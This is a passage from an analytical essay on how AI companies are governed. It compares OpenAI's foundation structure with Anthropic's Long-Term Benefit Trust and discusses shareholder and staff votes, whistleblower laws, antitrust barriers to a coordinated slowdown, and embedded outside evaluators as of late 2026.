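They see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, and the researchers with the strongest reputation for caring about safety eventually left to start competing companies. OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result.

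Fried and Reiter describe the guardians at both companies as fully insulated from investors, yet the guardians lost in both cases. Unilever bypassed its directors, and OpenAI's directors gave in to people who had no formal power over them. One could equally conclude that these guardians had too little power, as the superstakeholder theory suggests. Under both interpretations, the guardians had legal authority but not enough practical support. The interpretations differ over the remedy, since making guardians easier to remove would prevent reckless decisions but also make it easier to ignore them when they are right.

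Two failures are also a small sample, and disasters are easier to notice than successes. The independent directors may have won important concessions during the two decades in which they and Unilever settled their disagreements privately. A guardian may also restrain managers without ever objecting, because they know that it could.

### OpenAI after 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to Fried and Reiter, it appoints every director of the new company and can veto major transactions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can block any company action related to safety or security. The company's directors must ignore investors' interests on those matters.

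The OpenAI Foundation has put all but one of its directors on the company's board. The same people therefore run the company and guard its mission, and they would have to object as guardians to a product launch they had approved as company directors. The overlap does make it easier for them to know what the company is doing.

Fried and Reiter conclude that the restructuring did little to reduce the risk of another crisis like the one in 2023, because the Foundation's directors still choose their own successors and investors still cannot remove them. But the restructuring also gave the Foundation about 26 per cent of the company's shares, then worth about $130 billion. If a delay reduced the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion for its other work. This may make its directors less reckless, or more reluctant to act at all.

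Denmark has older examples of foundations with a large financial stake. These foundations control several listed companies, and their boards appoint their own successors. The best known of the companies is the drug maker Novo Nordisk, where the Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 77 per cent of the votes and 28 per cent of the capital. Research led by the economist Steen Thomsen has found that such companies tend to survive longer than others, which suggests that outside investors and self-appointed controllers can coexist. But the board of a Danish foundation usually wants the company to prosper, so conflict with investors is less likely than at an AI company whose guardians may have to stop it from selling its best product.

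### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must balance this purpose against the interests of shareholders and of people affected by the company's conduct. This gives them more discretion on safety than OpenAI's directors, who cannot weigh investors' interests in safety decisions.

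The Long-Term Benefit Trust oversees Anthropic through a single share, which carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive or set strategy itself, so it has to rely on the directors it chooses.

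The trust did not always have the board majority it was entitled to. In October 2026, shortly before the listing, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the blogger loops (2026), described a board with seven seats. Shareholders had elected three directors, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The trust was entitled to choose four but had filled only three seats, because one of its directors had resigned in May and it had not replaced him. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie, so for about five months the trust's directors could have lost a vote to the other three.

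A large enough majority of shareholders could also terminate the trust and remove its directors, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". They think it makes Anthropic's guardians less likely to act rashly and lets investors replace them if they do. It also gives the trustees a reason to avoid a confrontation even when they believe the mission requires one. As loops pointed out, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not read the terms on which investors could dissolve the trust.

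### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders now jointly hold another special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters no matter how many new shares the company issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of them can usually decide. The public's shares carry the remaining votes.

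A bidder who bought every publicly owned share would still have only 49.9 per cent of the votes and no say over the trust's directors. This prevents the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales thought could happen to a clean company, but it does not reduce pressure from staff and suppliers.

The founders can elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust nominates a director for its fourth seat, but the board's nominating committee must consent, and the founders will probably control that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. If this is right, the trust and the founders can each count on three of the seven seats, and the trust has a majority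 only if the founders accept its nominee for the seventh.

The listing also seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to do so together. Employees vote on such special matters through their own class of shares, and their voting power depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. This partly addresses the superstakeholder problem in an unusual way, by giving the most influence to employees who have given up the most money. But if founders and staff now decide whether the trust survives, the trust protects Anthropic's mission much better from outside investors than from the people who run the company.

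The table compares the main features of the three structures.

| | OpenAI in 2023 | OpenAI since 2025 | Anthropic since its listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Nonprofit's board | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Who chooses the guardians | Existing directors | Existing directors | Existing trustees |
| Guardian's power over the company's board | Controlled the company directly | Appoints every director | Chooses four of seven, one apparently with the founders' consent |
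| Guardian's financial stake | Profits above the investors' limit | About 26 per cent of the shares at the restructuring | None |
| Who can overrule or remove the guardian | Nobody, formally | Nobody among the investors | Founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading |

If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the founders' share without paying for it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The trust then keeps its seats, and ordinary shareholders elect the other directors. The Standard adds that directors will serve staggered three-year terms from that point, which makes it harder for a hostile buyer to replace the board quickly.

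How the trust would use its power is uncertain. thezvi thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The membership of the board's safety and risk committee partly supports this view. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have managed large organisations, but neither made his career in AI research.

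### Pressure from the stock market

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and trading opened at $111.50. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Dario Amodei promised the same day that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Eleven days later he announced the six-week training delay. The delay was a modest sacrifice, but it is some evidence against thezvi's prediction, based on the filing, that Anthropic would not slow down by itself.

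The founders have strong financial reasons to care about the share price. In September, each owned more than 240 million ordinary shares, including some stock options, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, so the price affects their charities more than their own spending, but they may still be reluctant to lose money they hope to give away.

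Anthropic's suppliers may put more pressure on it. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, slightly more than a full year's revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are both suppliers and shareholders. Most of the partners' shares carry no votes, but Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing to meet these commitments, however its shareholders vote.

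Anthropic held $131.8 billion at the end of September, enough to cover nearly two years of payments at that rate even without the proceeds of the listing. It could therefore afford a delay of several months. A halt of several years would be much harder to afford, unless the company could renegotiate its contracts or persuade investors to fund the halt.

OpenAI has postponed its own listing. Altman said in September 2026 that the company would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 and had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

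Fried and Reiter's argument implies that investors should be warier of OpenAI, whose guardians they cannot remove, than of Anthropic. The two companies' fortunes in late 2026 fit this, but investors had other reasons to be wary of OpenAI, which had just had several serious security incidents and was making much larger operating losses than Anthropic.

### Who guards the guardians

A board or trust set up to protect a company's mission may abandon it, and few people have the right to stop this. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not the people a public benefit corporation is supposed to benefit, can sue its directors for failing to balance its purpose against profit. If the company is listed, the shareholders suing must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

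Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024 to enforce its original purpose. He claimed that its leaders had betrayed the charitable mission he had funded. The verdict in May 2026 left the restructured company in place.

State officials have had more effect. In December 2024 OpenAI's board proposed a restructuring under which the nonprofit would have given up control of the business. The board dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. The attorneys general allowed the final version only on conditions that included keeping the safety committee under the nonprofit. The nonprofit kept its power over the company largely because public officials outside OpenAI had the authority to object.

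## Votes, protected dissent and outside rules

Companies can have checks besides mission guardians and state officials, and different checks suit different problems. If people dislike an outcome but none of them feels able to prevent it, the company can put the decision to a vote or make one named person answer for it. If they are hiding what they think or know, they need a safe way to speak. If competitors leave the company little choice, a remedy has to apply to them too.

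### Putting the question to shareholders

In Hart and Zingales's takeover example, each shareholder who sells gets the money whatever happens to the company. A vote removes that private reward. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares voting with selling shares or boycotting products. In the paper's model, a binding vote gives the best result for society if most shareholders care even slightly about other people. Selling or boycotting gives that result only if everybody cares a good deal, because less scrupulous investors and customers buy some of what the others avoid. If most shareholders are purely selfish, a vote achieves nothing and the other two methods work better.

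Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, give the example of a vote on whether the retailer Costco should stop using antibiotics in raising chickens. Stopping would cost the company 120 and would be worth 180 to the public, because fewer bacteria would become resistant to drugs. A shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the company loses 120*s*, and the other shareholders lose the rest. If the shareholder gives other people's interests a weight λ, they vote to stop when

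λ[180 − 120(1 − *s*)] > 120*s*.

With three equal shareholders, λ must be above 0.4, but with 100 it only needs to be above about 0.02, because each shareholder then gives up very little and the benefit to others is still large.

The result holds only if the benefit is larger than the cost. If stopping were worth only 100 to the public, none of the 100 shareholders would vote for it, however much they cared about others. A vote to slow down one AI company could fail for this reason, because if its rivals carried on and took its customers, the public might gain less than the shareholders lost. Costco could also estimate the benefit and the cost fairly well, whereas people disagree enormously about the danger from the next AI model. Hart and Zingales accept that voting may go wrong when shareholders disagree about the facts.

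Real votes are also weaker than the one in the model. Broccardo and colleagues report that 20 per cent of environmental and social proposals at American companies won a majority in 2021, up from 3 per cent in 2016. But the four successful proposals that Hart and Zingales describe were all requests for information. At DuPont, 81 per cent of shareholders voted for the company to disclose how much plastic it released, which did not require it to release less.

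Someone also has to pay to put a proposal on the ballot, and a small shareholder has little reason to. Most people own shares through funds, which almost always vote for whatever they think will raise financial value. Hart and Zingales suggest that investors could choose a ready-made set of voting guidelines, as voters choose a party, and have their shares voted that way.

Even this would change little at the leading AI companies, because ordinary shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders on general matters or choose OpenAI's directors.

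### Putting it to the staff

A company could let its employees vote instead. Broccardo and colleagues mainly consider workers' ability to refuse to work for a company, which they treat as similar to a boycott, but their reasoning about votes also applies to employees. In the example of the eight engineers, each could earn a bonus by approving an unsafe product, whether or not that approval made a difference. The company could instead hold a secret majority vote and pay the bonus to all of them or to none. A yes vote could then earn an engineer the bonus only if it also caused the harm, so they would all have reason to vote no.

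Unlike Costco's small shareholders, many employees of AI companies have most of their savings in one company. A delay that lowers the share price may cost them a house. They might also vote for something that harms outsiders, as a board might. A staff vote has the same weakness as a shareholder vote if rivals can take over the work.

Staff have begun to organise without a formal vote. The Irish Times describes a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Such a group can make workers who refuse feel less alone, but managers can ignore it unless its members are hard to replace.

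### One name for each decision

Britain tried the opposite approach with its banks, giving each important responsibility to one person. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016 for banks and later covered insurers.

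Regulators must approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of their responsibilities. The firm also maps who is responsible for what. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, regulators can ask whether that manager took reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who alone must approve a decision cannot easily argue that a colleague would have approved it anyway. The firm could still look for a more willing manager, but regulators would have to approve the replacement.

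The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers, surveyed firms for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Of those who responded, 94 per cent of senior managers and 96 per cent of firms thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the survey covered fewer than a tenth of the institutions concerned. A sample of about 120 firms can still be informative. The greater problem is that the PRA was asking firms it supervises whether its rules worked, and it advised caution for this reason. Everyone Reid interviewed insisted on anonymity.

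An independent survey found a smaller improvement. The Banking Standards Board asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. The new regime may have contributed, but banking also changed in other ways over those years.

There is less evidence that managers are punished for their failures. In about four and a half years, firms told the PRA of only 16 cases in which they had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, although the regime covered about 7,850 senior posts. The PRA thought this number modest, but found it hard to say how many cases there should have been. It had opened investigations into 26 people since 2016, and those it had completed mainly concerned conduct under the older rules. It could not show that the regime had led firms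 to cut bonuses more often.

The regime probably made it clearer who was responsible for what. An equivalent for AI companies could name one person who decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and another who must make sure warnings from different teams reach the same person. It would have less effect on the pace of development, because a chief executive who speeds up to match a rival is already easy to identify.

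### Asking people what they think

When members wrongly believe they are alone in their doubts, a company can correct them at little cost by running an anonymous survey and sharing the results with all staff. If only the chief executive sees the results, everyone else will still think they are alone.

Employees may not trust a promise of anonymity, especially in a small team. A version of a technique that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 gives them better protection. Each employee is asked a question, such as whether the company is moving too fast, and privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully. A "yes" therefore reveals little about the person who gave it. But if 65 per cent of 1,000 employees answer "yes", about 50 points of that come from the coins and 15 from the half who answered truthfully, so around 30 per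 cent of staff think the company is moving too fast. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way.

An outside body could ask staff at several AI companies the same questions each year, as the Banking Standards Board did with banks. The answers would show whether concern was growing, though staff turnover could distort the trend, and whether one company's staff were much more worried than another's. They would also provide evidence about the views of the more than nine in ten employees who did not sign *Pacing the Frontier*.

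A survey cannot uncover a danger that nobody has recognised. At General Motors, a question about safety concerns probably would not have revealed the ignition switch defect. GM needed someone to connect the stalling with the airbag failures. An internal reporting channel can help if it accepts reports of small oddities as well as accusations, and the people who read them can see reports from every department.

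### Protecting people who report a danger

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of AI developers from retaliation if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with authority over them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's requirements, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

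SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and quarterly updates to their own directors and officers. These updates may encourage reports from people who expect their managers to ignore them.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect workers nationwide who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations of federal law, and stop companies from using employment contracts to remove that protection.

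Laws of this kind work best when one person knows about a specific hidden danger. They offer little to someone like Jacob Coxon, who objected to the direction of the whole industry. Their protection is also limited, because a researcher who wins a wrongful dismissal case may still find that other companies do not want to hire her.

### Rules that apply to competitors

If every company would slow down or take more care provided that the others did, a government can require them all to do so. Most existing rules only aim to make dangerous behaviour visible. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

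Illinois lawmakers have taken up independent audits in SB 315. An auditor can check whether a company does what it says, which makes false promises riskier. But if the audit only compares conduct with the company's own policy, the company can pass by adopting a weak one.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever their developers are based. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

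A fine has to be large to restrain a company that gains from racing. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A European fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue would come to about $2 billion if the company's revenue stayed at that rate for a year. But neither SB 53 nor the European law limits how fast a company can develop AI.

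### Why companies fear a joint slowdown

AI companies could try to slow down together without waiting for a government, but American competition law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits against their harms. But some agreements, normally including those to limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification.

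Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause could count as an unlawful agreement, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products. A company that pauses alone avoids this risk because it has made no agreement. But an effective joint pause needs commitments, notices to the other companies, inspections and some consequence for cheating, and each of these also helps a plaintiff prove that the companies made an agreement.

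Companies could argue that their purpose was safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, claiming that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is so great and would fall on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and could have to pay three times the plaintiffs' losses.

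The legal risk of an agreement between companies depends on what they promise. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. Courts would probably accept the research agreement more readily, but it would not remove the pressure to race.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against the companies behind those products, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They claim that the companies formed an illegal agreement when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to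 each company slowing down by itself.

Public support for an essay is weak evidence of a binding deal, especially since Musk said at the time that research was unlikely to slow. But defending even a weak case is expensive. In November a federal judge in California refused to let Musk's company separate itself from a class action of this kind (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the companies had agreed to anything.

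### Exemptions, guidance and statutes

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Altman had said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work on safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

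Officials have been sceptical of an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way to keep competitors out. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern.

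Both men are probably right about much of what safety teams want to share. In 2014 the two agencies said that companies were unlikely to break competition law by exchanging technical information about cyber threats, and warnings about a flaw in an AI model are similar. But the release date and abilities of the next model are among the main things AI companies compete on, and an official's statement that the law allows safety work does not cover agreements between companies about them.

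Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that keep out competitors. Another thought developers had already shown they could not be relied on, so the government should regulate AI in advance. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also believes companies have more room to cooperate than the argument about an exemption suggests.

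Companies currently have little general guidance on collaborating with competitors. ITIF, a Washington think tank, criticises the Biden administration in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) for withdrawing the previous guidelines without replacing them. The two agencies have since opened an inquiry into new ones. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. But guidance mainly covers what the agencies will do, and subscribers or state attorneys general could still sue.

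A statute would solve the problem more completely. Felstead argues that if the law required every developer to stop at a given level of capability, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, not conspiring with its rivals. A statute could also impose penalties, which are necessary if developers face a prisoner's dilemma, though reliable information about rivals might be enough if they face an assurance game.

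### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could supply some of that information, and a company can admit them without making an agreement with a competitor. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models.

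Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can insist on narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the hidden information. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs permission to publish. Reuters reported earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

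Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. It presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which leading AI companies voluntarily promised in September 2026 to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

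Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the officials American regulators station inside large banks. Bank supervisors have a legal right to be there and can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can only publish what it finds. Both companies also choose their own evaluators, who may worry about losing access if they are too critical. Even so, outsiders who can see several teams' work might notice connections that employees miss, as the plaintiff's expert did when he compared GM's old and new switches.

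### What was in place in December 2026

| Measure | Main problem it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Silence and hidden risks | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Silence | Proposed in Congress in 2025 |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Competition | In force since August 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Competition and hidden risks | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
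| White House Accord | Competition and hidden risks | Signed, but voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Hidden risks | Begun, with METR's access the widest |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Hidden risks | First agreements signed, fuller access promised |
| New guidance on cooperation between competitors | Legal barriers to coordination | Under consideration that autumn |
| Antitrust exemption for a slowdown | Legal barriers to coordination | Requested by companies |

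Britain's regime for senior managers was in force only in financial services.

### The case against more constraint

Rules cost money, and the costs tend to grow. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) describes the regime as widely credited with making financial firms safer. Yet the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* repeats an aim it shares with the regulators, to halve the burden the regime imposes. In the PRA's earlier survey, small and medium-sized firms were less convinced than large ones that the regime's demands were proportionate.

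Such costs can protect established companies, which is the worry behind Ferguson's remark about moats. A $10 million audit would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could put a start-up out of business. Lawmakers can exempt small developers from some requirements, as SB 53 does with its heaviest duties, but a small developer with a dangerous model would then face less scrutiny.

Constraints may also let a less careful competitor take the lead, which was the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge to halt development. A rule for all American companies has the same weakness internationally, since Chinese companies already make competitive models. According to Tom's Hardware, the state newspaper China Daily complained that a safety framework without China "is not quite global". The competitive harm to American companies depends on how far ahead they are and how long the rule delays them,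 so this objection is much stronger against a pause of several years than against a month of extra testing.

Finally, a rule can make the original problem worse by adding people to a decision. Suppose that one reviewer who knows the decision is hers notices a dangerous flaw 80 per cent of the time. If a new rule replaces her with a committee of five, each of whom relies on the others and notices the flaw only 20 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of them notices it falls to 67 per cent. General Motors had committees for catching such faults, and some reviewers in the AI teams approved work without pointing out obvious conflicts. The Associated Press reported that the White House Accord calls for a board committee. Such a committee is more likely to help if one member has to sign each decision and explain it afterwards.
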